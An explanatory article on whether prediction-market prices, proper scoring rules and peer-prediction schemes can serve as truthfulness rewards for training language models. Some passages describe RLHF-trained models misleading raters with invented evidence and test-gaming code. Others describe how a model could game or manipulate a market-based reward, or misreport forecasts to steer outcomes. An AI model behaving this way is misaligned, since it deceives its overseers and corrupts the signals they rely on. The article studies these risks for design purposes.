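# Prediction markets on claims as a truthfulness signal for training AI models

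## What a prediction market is and what a truthfulness signal has to do

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated claim turns out true and nothing otherwise. Traders have used such markets to bet on elections, disease outbreaks, film revenues and company sales. A contract that pays $1 is worth more when its claim is more likely, so its price serves as a running estimate of the claim's probability. Some AI researchers hope to use that estimate as a signal of whether a language model's assertions are true. Developers could then reward a model based on that signal during training, or check the model against it afterwards.

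A developer can run a program to find out whether it works, but has no comparable test for a summary of the medical literature, a forecast of next year's inflation or an explanation of why a company failed. A prediction market is appealing here because the developer doesn't need to know the answer. It is enough that someone has better information than the current price reflects and will bet on it, and that somebody later rules on who was right.

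### The contract and its price

*Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes a contract that pays $1 if avian flu is officially confirmed to have reached the United States before a set date. Suppose it trades at 20 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 35% expects to collect an average of 35 cents per contract, and so expects to profit by buying. A trader who puts it at 10% expects to profit by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody with money to spare sees a profit in moving it further. This is why people usually read a 20-cent price as a 20% probability. That reading is approximate because it assumes that traders care only about their average winnings and can afford to act on what they know.

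Resolution is the ruling, by a stated source and procedure, that the claim was true or false. The claim therefore needs a deadline and wording that a stranger could settle. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, use a question from 12 December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and bring it back by June 2024. It resolved to yes on 14 March 2024. On many markets run by Polymarket, a large betting platform, a proposer submits the outcome and puts up a bond, and a challenge period follows. Contracts pay out according to the ruling, so traders are pricing the chance of a particular ruling, which is usually the same as the chance that the claim is true.

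Most large markets match traders with each other through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. On Polymarket, $1 creates one Yes share and one No share, and the winning share is later worth $1. In the example in Polymarket's *Prices orderbook*, the highest offer to buy Yes is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, even if nobody has traded at that price. If the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site displays the last traded price instead, which may be old if the market is quiet. Anyone who uses "the market price" in a training run therefore has to specify which of these prices they mean.

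Polymarket and Kalshi, the two leading platforms, both take real money. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, put their combined monthly volume at $53 billion in July 2026, up from $26 billion in May and less than $1 billion two years before. Sports betting drove most of the recent growth. Manifold uses play money, which has no cash value. Metaculus is a forecasting site without trading. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters there stake nothing. They post probabilities, receive scores for accuracy, and compete for leaderboard places and prizes. Lee and colleagues still count Metaculus as a prediction market and suggest using its data for training alongside Polymarket's. The lack of trading matters because a Metaculus number is an average of stated opinions, and forecasters lose no money when they are wrong.

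### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right or wrong, so forecasters need a rule for scoring probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The two scores differ on confident mistakes, because the Brier score can't be worse than 1 and the logarithmic score has no lower limit. Someone who gave 1% to an event that then occurred gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of −4.6.

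Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. The proof for each rule takes one line, where p is the probability the forecaster believes and r is the probability they report.

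- Brier: the expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when r = p.
- Logarithmic: the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p, where the score peaks.

A natural-looking rule can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability assigned to the correct outcome. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but reporting 100% raises it to 0.80. The rule rewards exaggeration, so a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

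A good average score can come from calibration or discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated if claims given probability p turn out true a share p of the time. They discriminate well if they separate the claims that turn out true from those that turn out false. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) illustrates the difference with sports. In a sport without draws, every game has one winner and one loser, so a forecaster who gives every team 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. A forecaster who names a winner with certainty and is wrong in 1% of games is less well calibrated but far more informative. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes weather forecasts that only repeat the historical record for the date and place. These are calibrated by construction but often too vague to be of much help.

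The Brier score takes in both properties, and some algebra pulls them apart. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Then, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step, the average Brier score equals

calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true. Discrimination is the average squared distance between those shares and the overall share of true claims. (Statisticians call this term "resolution", which in prediction markets means a ruling.) Uncertainty depends only on the mix of questions, and equals 0.25 when half the claims are true. On such a mix, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0 − 0 + 0.25. Suppose another forecaster sorts the claims into two equal piles, says 80% for one and 20% for the other, and is right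 about both rates. Discrimination is then 0.3² = 0.09, and the score falls to 0.16. If the same forecaster says 95% and 5% instead, the score worsens to 0.1825, though the sorting is as good as before. Anyone with a record of past outcomes can correct this overconfidence by relabelling the piles, but relabelling can't make a constant 50% useful, because that forecaster hasn't sorted the claims at all.

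### A market maker that always quotes a price

Order books work badly when few people care about a claim. A trader who knows the answer earns nothing unless someone takes the other side, and most claims a language model makes would attract few traders. An automated market maker avoids this problem by always quoting a price and trading with anyone who accepts it, at the operator's expense. The standard design is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson based on the logarithmic score.

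*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market scoring rule as a score that people take turns holding. The operator posts an opening probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with their own. When the question resolves, each trader receives the score of their own probability and pays the score of the one they replaced, so traders make money if they improved the forecast and lose money if they worsened it. Since each trader pays the previous one, the intermediate payments cancel. The operator pays only the difference between the scores of the final and opening probabilities, however many people traded.

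In practice the market maker sells shares. For a claim with two outcomes, let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold. The cost function is

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

a trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it, and the price of a Yes share is e^(q₁/b) divided by (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)). The constant b, which the operator chooses, governs how many shares it takes to move the price.

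With b = 100 and no shares sold, the price starts at 0.50. A trader who believes the claim is 80% likely buys Yes shares until the price reaches 0.80. That requires e^(q₁/100) = 4, or 100 ln 4 ≈ 138.6 shares. They cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 ≈ 91.6, or about 66 cents each. The shares pay 138.6 if the claim is true, for a profit of 47.0, and nothing if it is false, for a loss of 91.6. The logarithmic score gives the same figures, since 100 ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 and 100 ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.6. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states the general rule that a trader's profit is the change in the logarithmic score.

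The trader could have stopped earlier or gone further. For someone who believes 80%, neither pays as well:

| Price after the trade | Shares bought | Cost, lost if the claim is false | Profit if the claim is true | Expected profit at a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | 14.8 |

*LOPMM* (2026) gives the operator's loss when the claim is true as b times the logarithm of the ratio of the final price to the opening price. The price cannot pass 1, so from an opening of 0.50 the operator can lose at most b ln 2, which is 69.3 here. A smaller b reduces the operator's maximum loss and the trader's possible profit in the same proportion. At b = 10 the trade above risks 9.2 to win 4.7, which may be too little to persuade someone who would have to read three papers to form a view. Chen and Pennock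 describe choosing b as more art than science.

### How language models learn from reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, some procedure assigns each answer a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, so the answers the model learns to give depend on how the reward is assigned.

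One source of reward is human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two answers to the same query, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Developers fit a separate reward model to those choices, and its scores then guide training. The other source is a mechanical check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or tests that a program must pass. This works well in mathematics and coding, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) is one of several attempts to extend it to tasks, such as creative writing, where no such check exists. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that a reward built from preferences is at best a proxy for what developers want, and that optimizing hard for a proxy exposes the cases where it differs from what they want.

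With human ratings, one such place is the gap between being right and seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this gap on two tasks with known answers, questions about long passages and programming problems. They trained small models with ordinary RLHF methods, then asked 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per question and ten per program. After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained models had picked up habits no one had asked for, such as defending a wrong choice with selective or invented evidence, and writing programs that passed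 the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. The models date from 2024 and had about 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism does not depend on model size, because hurried raters can reward only what they notice.

In the experiment, Wen and colleagues paid the programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for an incorrect one, and $2 for admitting they were unsure. An evaluator who had no idea could therefore expect $5 by pretending to be certain. The researchers knowingly used a scoring rule that was not proper because they wanted to discourage evaluators from staying undecided, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities.

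Many claims are true or false but slow or expensive to settle. They fall between arithmetic, which a computer can check, and essays, which only taste can judge. Markets might help with these claims in one of two ways. Developers could compute an outcome reward from how a claim resolved, or a price reward from its market price, before the claim resolves or without it ever resolving. Only the price reward relies on traders. An outcome reward needs just a ruling on the claim, and it borrows the proper scoring rule from the theory of markets.

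A model is truthful when what it asserts is true, and honest when what it asserts matches what it believes. A model that learned an outdated drug dose from its training text and repeats it is honest but untruthful. A model that computes one answer but states another to please the user is dishonest, even if the stated answer happens to be true. Resolution compares an assertion with the world, so rewards based on it measure truthfulness and don't directly measure honesty. They can still encourage honesty if the model states a probability and a proper rule scores it, because stating anything other than its best estimate then lowers its expected reward. This argument applies only to the stated probability, and it assumes that training has succeeded in making the model maximise the score.

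### What a usable signal needs

A truthfulness signal must first be accurate on the kinds of claims that models make. A good record on elections is weak evidence that market prices will be accurate on chemistry or case law. The signal's ability to separate true claims from false ones (discrimination) matters more than its calibration. If every claim traded at its base rate, prices would be calibrated, but every answer would earn the same price reward, and training could not use it to favor one answer over another. Random errors slow learning, but errors that correlate with a feature of the wording, such as a confident tone, teach the model to produce more of that feature, as happened with the human raters.

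Then there is coverage. People ask language models about nearly everything, while traders go where the entertainment is, and Radde's figures show that to be sport. Subsidised markets could reach further, but only as far as claims that someone can eventually settle. Chen and Pennock name the quality of a film and the extinction of the human race as questions that no ordinary prediction market can handle, the one because it is subjective and the other because nobody would be left to collect. (Peer prediction, a family of payment rules that compare people's reports with each other, is an attempt to do without the ruling.)

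Making the signal faster or cheaper tends to make it less accurate. The SpaceX question took three months to resolve, which is a long wait for a single reward, and many claims worth checking would take years. A price is available immediately, but it is only as good as the traders' guess about the eventual ruling. In an LMSR market with b = 100 dollars, the operator can lose up to $69.30 per claim, so 10,000 claims could cost $693,000. Cutting b to 1 dollar reduces that to $6,930, but a trader who moves a price from 0.50 to 0.80 can then earn at most 47 cents, which is too little for a human expert to study the claim, though it might be enough for a cheap AI model.

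The hardest property to secure is resistance to gaming by the party that the signal rewards. Properness gives limited protection, because it makes honesty the best strategy only for a forecaster who ignores the later effects of a report. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, constructs a case in which an expert receives one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, the public receives one on Monday, and any two clues that differ reveal the answer exactly. If the expert reports truthfully on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public works out the answer on Monday, leaving the expert nothing to gain. By staying silent, the expert has a 75% chance of announcing it on Tuesday. Under the logarithmic rule, staying silent earns a higher expected score, even though the rule is proper.

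A language model in training can game the signal in other ways. If its reward is simply the price of whatever it asserts, it can score well by asserting things that nobody doubts, or by phrasing a claim so vaguely that any ruling will favour it. If traders read the model's own arguments before they bet, a persuasive argument raises the price whether or not the claim is true, which is the same weakness that human ratings have. A model that can trade, or influence whoever makes the ruling, can raise its reward more directly.

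These requirements are stricter when a developer uses the market as a reward than when it uses the market for audit. Using it as a reward means feeding prices or outcomes into training, which takes a great many claims that settle quickly and cheaply. Training also puts constant pressure on the signal and will find any flaw in it. Using it for audit means putting a sample of a model's claims to a market and comparing the prices or rulings with what the model said. An auditor can use just a few hundred claims, wait months for them to resolve and spend more money on each. The pressure to game the signal is also weaker, at least until the developer starts using the audit to choose between models or retrain them.

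## Theory: when a price is a good estimate that a claim is true

A reward based on a market price can only be as good as that price, and the usual case for trusting prices is that traders want to make money. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that either a prediction market is at least as accurate as the best expert, or anyone can get rich by betting on what that expert says. Suppose a forecaster with a long record of success gives a candidate a 90% chance while the market sells Yes at 30 cents. Early buyers triple their money on average, and people keep buying until the price matches the forecast.

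Whether traders correct a wrong price depends on how much they can earn by doing so. Traders on Futuur, a small site, once priced the claim that humans would not reach Mars by 2024 at only 75%. Astral Codex Ten estimated that correcting this price meant locking up about $100 for a year to make about $33. On PredictIt, a deal with US regulators capped each bet at $850, but removing the site's slight conservative lean would have taken roughly $85,000. Traders also have to trust the site. A trader who sees a 10% error but fears a 15% chance that the site will collapse, steal the money or rule wrongly is better off not betting.

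### Combining clues that nobody holds together

A market price can combine clues held by many people. Suppose an LMSR market opens at 0.50 and two traders each have one clue. Each clue points to the right answer 80% of the time, and both point to Yes. If a pollster asked the traders separately, each would say 80%, so the average would also be 80%. In the market, the first trader moves the price to 0.80. The second trader reads that price as odds of 4 to 1, multiplies them by the 4 to 1 odds from their own clue to get 16 to 1, and moves the price to 0.94. This is the probability that someone with both clues should assign to Yes.

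*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives conditions under which the price correctly combines traders' clues. The clues must be independent given the true answer, and every trader must know how reliable such clues are. Each trader must also trade only once and believe that the others are rational. If two traders had read the same newspaper article, and it supported a probability of 0.80, their combined evidence would support only 0.80. But if the second trader mistook the article for new evidence, they would push the price to 0.94. Copies of a single language model trading with each other would come close to this case.

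Traders who can choose when to trade may hold back, as in Ban's example of the silent expert. Schoenebeck and colleagues describe a claim with a 2% starting probability and clues that are right 80% of the time. The first clue pointing to Yes raises the probability only to about 8%, while the third raises it from 25% to 57%. On average the third report improves the score most, so a trader who expects to be first has a reason to wait. Traders may instead rush when they could all find the same fact, because only the first to trade on it earns anything. In one version of their model, the traders together spend as much on competing to be first as the information is worth.

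### What the price averages

The traders in the LMSR example treat each other's trades as evidence. Real traders often just disagree, which makes it less clear what the price measures. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) works this out for traders who have fixed budgets and care only about their expected winnings. Such a trader stakes the whole budget on Yes if the price is below the probability they assign to the claim, and on No if it is above. A trader who thinks the price is one cent too low therefore bets as much as a trader with the same budget who thinks it is 50 cents too low.

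Suppose 90 traders have $1 each, 60 of them believe a claim is 30% likely, and the other 30 believe it is 90% likely. The mean belief is 50%, but the price settles at 33 cents. At that price the 30 optimists spend $30 on 90 Yes shares, and the 60 pessimists spend $60 on 90 No shares at 67 cents each, so every share has a taker. In general, if π is the price, the market balances when

π = the share of the money held by traders whose belief is above π.

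This condition only loosely limits how far above or below π the beliefs lie. Manski shows that the mean belief can be anything between π² and 2π − π². A price of 33 cents is therefore consistent with a mean belief from 11% to 56%, and a price of 50 cents with one from 25% to 75%. At 95 cents the range narrows to between 90% and just under 100%. Learning from the price need not improve it, because traders who shift their beliefs towards the price but stay on the same side of it place the same bets as before, so the price does not move.

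Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered an earlier draft of Manski's paper by changing the traders' attitude to risk. Their traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Going from $1 to $2 is worth as much to them as going from $2 to $4, and they never risk losing everything unless they are certain. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

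y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

Each trader now bets more the further their belief is from the price, buying Yes shares if their belief is above it and No shares if it is below. The same 90 traders settle on a price of exactly 50 cents, which equals their mean belief. At that price, each optimist spends 80 cents of their dollar on 1.6 Yes shares, and each pessimist spends 40 cents on 0.8 No shares.

More precisely, the price equals the mean of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth. If the 30 optimists had $4 each, the price would be 70 cents even though no one had learned anything. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) object that the best-funded traders need not be the best informed, though they grant that budgets change as traders win and lose. Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue that the weighting may improve the forecast if accurate traders grow richer over time. That would take many settled bets, and a new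 market on an obscure subject has no such history.

Logarithmic utility is a convenient assumption, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other utility functions. When beliefs spanned about ten percentage points, the price usually stayed within one point of the mean belief. The gap widened as beliefs spread out, and it was largest for very likely and very unlikely claims. Bolder traders moved prices towards 50 cents, and more cautious ones moved them towards the extremes. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled said he was more likely to win. Under every combination of assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the mean belief that fitted both facts was close to 55%.

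Their model assumes more realistic traders than Manski's does, since few people would bet all their money on a one-cent edge. Manski accepts the logarithmic result and concludes that a price depends jointly on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. The economics blog Marginal Revolution called the objection a red herring in a 2004 post, *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*. Advocates of markets had claimed that prices predict events well, which Manski did not dispute, and not that prices equal traders' average belief.

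This last reply matters most for a truthfulness signal, because a developer wants to know whether a claim is true rather than what traders believe. But it makes the defence depend on the record of past prices. The mean belief is a good estimate of the truth if each trader's belief is the truth plus an independent error, since the errors then cancel, but averaging does not remove a misconception that most traders share.

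### Claims that take years to resolve

A trader who is certain that a price is wrong may still have no reason to correct it. The dollar behind each pair of Polymarket shares stays locked up as collateral, according to Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens*. If that dollar earns nothing, whoever put it up loses the interest it could have earned elsewhere, which may exceed the profit from correcting the price.

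Suppose a claim has a 2% chance of being true and resolves in ten years, and savings elsewhere earn 4% a year. A dollar payable in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰, or 67.6 cents, today. A Yes share is therefore worth 2% of that, about 1.4 cents, and a No share is worth 98% of it, about 66.2 cents. Buying No beats saving only when No costs less than 66.2 cents, which means Yes costs more than 33.8 cents. If enthusiasts bid Yes up to 20 cents, ten times the claim's true probability, a sceptic who plans to hold until the claim resolves does better with a savings account. The sceptic could sell early, but only at a profit if somebody else has pushed the Yes price down by then.

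Both leading platforms now pay interest on some positions. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, valued at the last traded price, to eligible US customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4% on a short list of events, such as the winner of the 2028 presidential election, and gives accurate long-term pricing as its reason. Let r be the yearly return elsewhere, i the interest on the position and n the number of years. If the price stays put and the trader moves each interest payment to the better account, a share that wins with probability p is worth buying below

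p / [(1 + r)ⁿ − i((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)/r].

For the 2% claim, the limits come out as follows:

| Years to resolution | Return elsewhere | Interest on the position | Buying Yes pays below | Buying No pays when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | none | 1.4 cents | 33.8 cents |
| 1 | 4% | none | 1.9 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 10 | 4% | 3.5% | 1.9 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 10 | 4% | 4% | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents |
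| 10 | 7% | none | 1.0 cents | 50.2 cents |
| 10 | 7% | 3.5% | 1.3 cents | 33.9 cents |

Kalshi's interest removes most of the problem for someone whose alternative is a 4% savings account. For someone who could earn 7% elsewhere, buying No is worthwhile only when Yes trades above 33.9 cents, down from 50.2 cents without interest, because Kalshi's rate is still 3.5 percentage points lower. Kalshi has been offering 7% on money behind a different product, perpetual futures, as a capped promotion. Both platforms can change their rates at any time, so traders can't count on ten years of interest.

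If a market pays no interest and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a ten-year claim that trades at 34 cents could have almost any probability from 2% to 50%, because a patient trader would not gain by moving the price if the probability were in that range. A reward based on price would treat all these claims alike, and a developer could not correct the error by subtracting a fixed bias.

Borrowing may help traders who know a lot but have little cash, because it lets them take larger positions. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Kalshi has asked its regulator for permission to lend to customers, though not for bets on sports, culture or what public figures will mention. But traders pay interest on a loan, so a ten-year bet still has to earn back ten years of interest.

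### How a manipulator can make prices better

The traders discussed so far all want to make money. A manipulator wants to move the price and is willing to lose money to do it. Hanson, who designed the LMSR, and the economist Ryan Oprea argued that manipulators can make prices more accurate.

Their argument builds on a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. An informed trader and some noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the truth, send orders to a market maker. The market maker sees only the total, so they can't tell how much of it came from the informed trader, and they set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. In Kyle's simplest version, if the typical size of the noise traders' combined order doubles, the informed trader doubles their own order and expects twice the profit, while the price reveals as much of their information as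 before.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader has a target price and is dissatisfied in proportion to the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders don't know the target, but they know what it is likely to be. If they expect the manipulator's orders to add 10 cents to the price, they discount it by 10 cents. The price ends up too high when the manipulator pushes harder than expected and too low when the push is weaker, so on average the manipulation doesn't shift the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulation acts as noise, which raises the profit from being informed. More people therefore become informed, and the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

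This result is about averages. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, distinguishes it from the case where everyone else's orders are already fixed. In that case, a manipulator who buys more raises the price, and anyone who reads the price then sees a wrong number. The benefit comes from traders who expected manipulation and prepared for it.

The model therefore requires traders who have money to spare, suspect that somebody may be manipulating the price, and can learn more by working harder. The first version of the paper, which Hanson and Oprea announced to a mailing list in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), also assumed that these traders were indifferent to risk. If traders suspect nothing, they will mistake the manipulator's orders for information and move their own estimates in the same direction. If they suspect manipulation but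 can't afford to bet against it, the price stays wrong.

In a thin market, the reward for preparing to correct a manipulated price can be trivial. If a claim is 50% likely, pushing its price from 0.50 to 0.80 in an LMSR market with b = $100 costs a manipulator $22.30 on average, and whoever pushes it back expects to gain the same amount. With b = $1, both figures fall to 22 cents. Somebody with $10 at stake on the price will gladly lose 22 cents, but nobody will spend an afternoon checking a claim to win that amount. Large platforms also have thin markets. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that patchy trading in financial events on both sites lets orders move prices by an outsize amount. Rothschild and Sethi point out the paradox that the more the public trusts a market's forecasts, the more a manipulator gains by distorting them.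 Laboratory tests of manipulation have produced mixed results.

A language model rewarded according to the market price of its claims has a motive to manipulate that price. Traders know the model would push the price up, because it always gains when its claims trade higher. By Hanson and Oprea's reasoning, traders could mark those claims down to compensate, but they would still need enough profit to justify finding out which claims to mark down.

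### Forecasts that change the outcome

All of this assumes that the truth of a claim doesn't depend on the forecast, but a published forecast of a bank run can start one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI estimates the chance of a run while its readers decide whether to withdraw their savings. Exactly three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are accurate once published, and the paper calls these fixed points. A fixed point p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. An AI that minimises its Brier score therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank is more likely to survive, over 90%.

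A forecaster whose forecast affects the event may do better still by reporting a false probability. Suppose a forecast of 70% would leave the chance of an event at 70%, and each point above that raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 80% raises the true chance to 72.5%, and the expected score improves to 0.725 × 0.04 + 0.275 × 0.64 = 0.205. This forecast overstates the probability by 7.5 points but scores better because the event has become easier to predict. The Brier score is still proper in the ordinary sense, because a bystander who could not affect the event would do best to report its true chance of 72.5%.

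Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in this way for some pattern of influence, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no claims, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. These rules are impractical because they penalize a small error near 67% vastly more than the same error near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee a forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

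When a forecast can affect the outcome, markets have an advantage over a single forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader is small, prices settle near a fixed point, where the price equals the event's probability given that price, because no trader holds enough shares to profit from shifting the outcome. A large trader can hold enough to do so. The blog post that grew into the paper, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, describes someone who already owns many Yes shares and buys more at a loss because the higher price makes the event more likely. Even with only small traders, a market could settle on a 90% chance of a bank run and be right because its price helped cause the run.

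When people use forecasts to choose between options, a forecaster can profit from a lie that no outcome will expose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij) gives an example in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster sees the better action chosen and expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who reports 20% for the better action gets the worse one chosen, forecasts it correctly at 25%, and expects about 0.19. Nobody takes the better action, so no outcome contradicts the false 20%. As a remedy, *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes having several forecasters compete for a fixed pot. A more predictable world then improves every competitor's score and gives none of them an advantage over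 the rest.

How much prices influence behaviour in practice is uncertain. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that prices change behaviour only when people find them credible and the movements last, and that donors and journalists respond more than voters do. After the first presidential debate of 2024, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket jumped by 11 cents, but only 2 cents of that remained four hours later. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, a jump of similar size lasted. The paper predicts that the lasting jump had more effect on donors and party leaders, but it does not measure what they did.

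Many of the claims a language model makes are about facts that a market price cannot change. For example, a price cannot change what a drug trial found in 2015, though it might sway the person judging the claim. Developers can also train a model on questions that have already resolved, where its answer cannot affect the recorded outcome. The model can again have an incentive to influence events if people act on its forecasts and the developer then rewards it based on how those events turned out.

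## Theory: paying for true reports when a claim never resolves

In the markets described so far, a trader's profit depends on an eventual ruling, but most of what a language model asserts will never get one. No event will settle whether a summary of a court judgment was fair or whether a tax cut caused a recession. A developer could hire a panel to rule on each claim, but would then need a reason to trust the panel. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) makes the same point about websites that let users rate each other's ratings, since the users who rate the ratings also need a reason to make an effort and be honest.

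Economists have therefore looked for ways to pay people based on how their reports compare with other reports. In their papers, a report is "truthful" if it matches what the reporter believes. For a language model, that would be called honesty, not truthfulness. A scheme can get everyone to report honestly and still reward a false claim that everyone believes.

### Peer prediction

The obvious scheme, paying two checkers when they agree about a claim, can reward lying. Suppose half of a model's claims are sound and half are flawed. A checker finds a sound claim convincing 85% of the time and a flawed one convincing 45% of the time, so 65% of claims seem convincing overall. (Miller and colleagues use these numbers in an example about product reviews.) If a checker finds a claim unconvincing, there is a 79% chance that it is flawed, but still a 54% chance that the other checker found it convincing.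 If the other checker reports honestly, the unconvinced checker is therefore more likely to be paid for calling the claim convincing.

Peer prediction fixes this by treating each report as a forecast of the other report. The operator knows the percentages above. If a checker says "convincing", the operator works out that the other checker will say the same with probability 71%. If the checker says "unconvincing", the probability that the other says "convincing" drops to 54%. The operator then looks at what the other checker said and pays the first one the logarithmic score of that forecast. For a checker who was not convinced, the expected scores are

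- honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- false report of "convincing": 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

so honesty pays better. The checkers don't have to do any of this arithmetic, as long as they trust the operator to do it. The operator can also add a constant to the scores and multiply them, which leaves honesty the best choice and makes the pay large enough to cover the work of reading the claim.

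Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, which means that a checker who expects the others to be honest loses by lying. The proof assumes that the operator and the checkers agree on the percentages, that the checkers care only about their expected pay, and that they have no other stake in the answer. It doesn't rule out other equilibria, and in this example there are several:

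| What both checkers do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report their honest impression | −0.63 |
| Always say "convincing" | −0.34 |
| Always say "unconvincing" | −0.77 |
| Say "convincing" for long answers and "unconvincing" for short ones (half are long) | −0.55 |

In every row, a checker who alone departs from the pattern is paid less. Calling everything convincing is an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports no longer depend on the claims. It also pays more than honesty and doesn't require reading the claims. The pattern based on length may be more dangerous in training, because it would teach a model to write long answers. Two copies of one language model might adopt such a pattern without coordinating, since they would respond to the same surface features. Peer prediction pays for a refined kind of agreement, which is evidence of truth only when the checkers reach it by examining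 the claim separately.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction needs an operator who already knows how often sound and flawed claims convince people. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets this information from the respondents. Each gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

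With the same percentages, 55% of a large group of checkers find a flawed claim unconvincing. The checkers who find it convincing predict that 29% of the group will say "unconvincing", and the others predict 46%. Prelec's formula takes the geometric mean of these predictions, which is 37.5%. "Unconvincing" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.55/0.375) = 0.38, while "convincing" is less common than predicted and scores −0.30. If the claim had been sound, "unconvincing" would have scored −0.73 and "convincing" 0.22.

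An unconvinced checker puts the chance of a flaw at 79%, so an honest answer has an expected score of about 0.15, against −0.19 for a dishonest one. Honesty scores higher even though the checker expects to be in the minority, which is the advantage Prelec claims for the method. A separate payment for accurate predictions keeps the predictions honest. If everyone says "convincing" and predicts that everyone else will too, the answer is as common as predicted and scores ln 1 = 0, whereas honest checkers average about 0.08.

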